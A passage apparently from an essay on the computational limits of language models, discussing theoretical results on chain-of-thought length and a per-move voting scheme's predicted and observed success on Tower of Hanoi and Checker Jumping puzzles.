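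Some theorems are informative in the same way. An earlier section described limits on what a transformer can compute with a chain of thought of a given length, and another showed that an agent that keeps only bounded summaries of old text is a finite automaton. These results identify limits on language models, much as the restrictions sought by Janssen and colleagues were meant to limit grammars.

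Meyerson and colleagues' calculations also make a testable prediction. If a model gets 1 move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the rate they measured for short replies, and accepts a move once that move leads by four votes, their formula gives a chance of about 99.9 per cent of solving the puzzle with 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves. Memory is not an obstacle, since it only has to hold the positions of the 30 disks.

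That forecast assumes that no move is much harder than the others, which is not true of Checker Jumping. With 12 checkers of each colour, the solution has only 168 moves, but o4-mini completed it in 16 per cent of runs with voting on every move.
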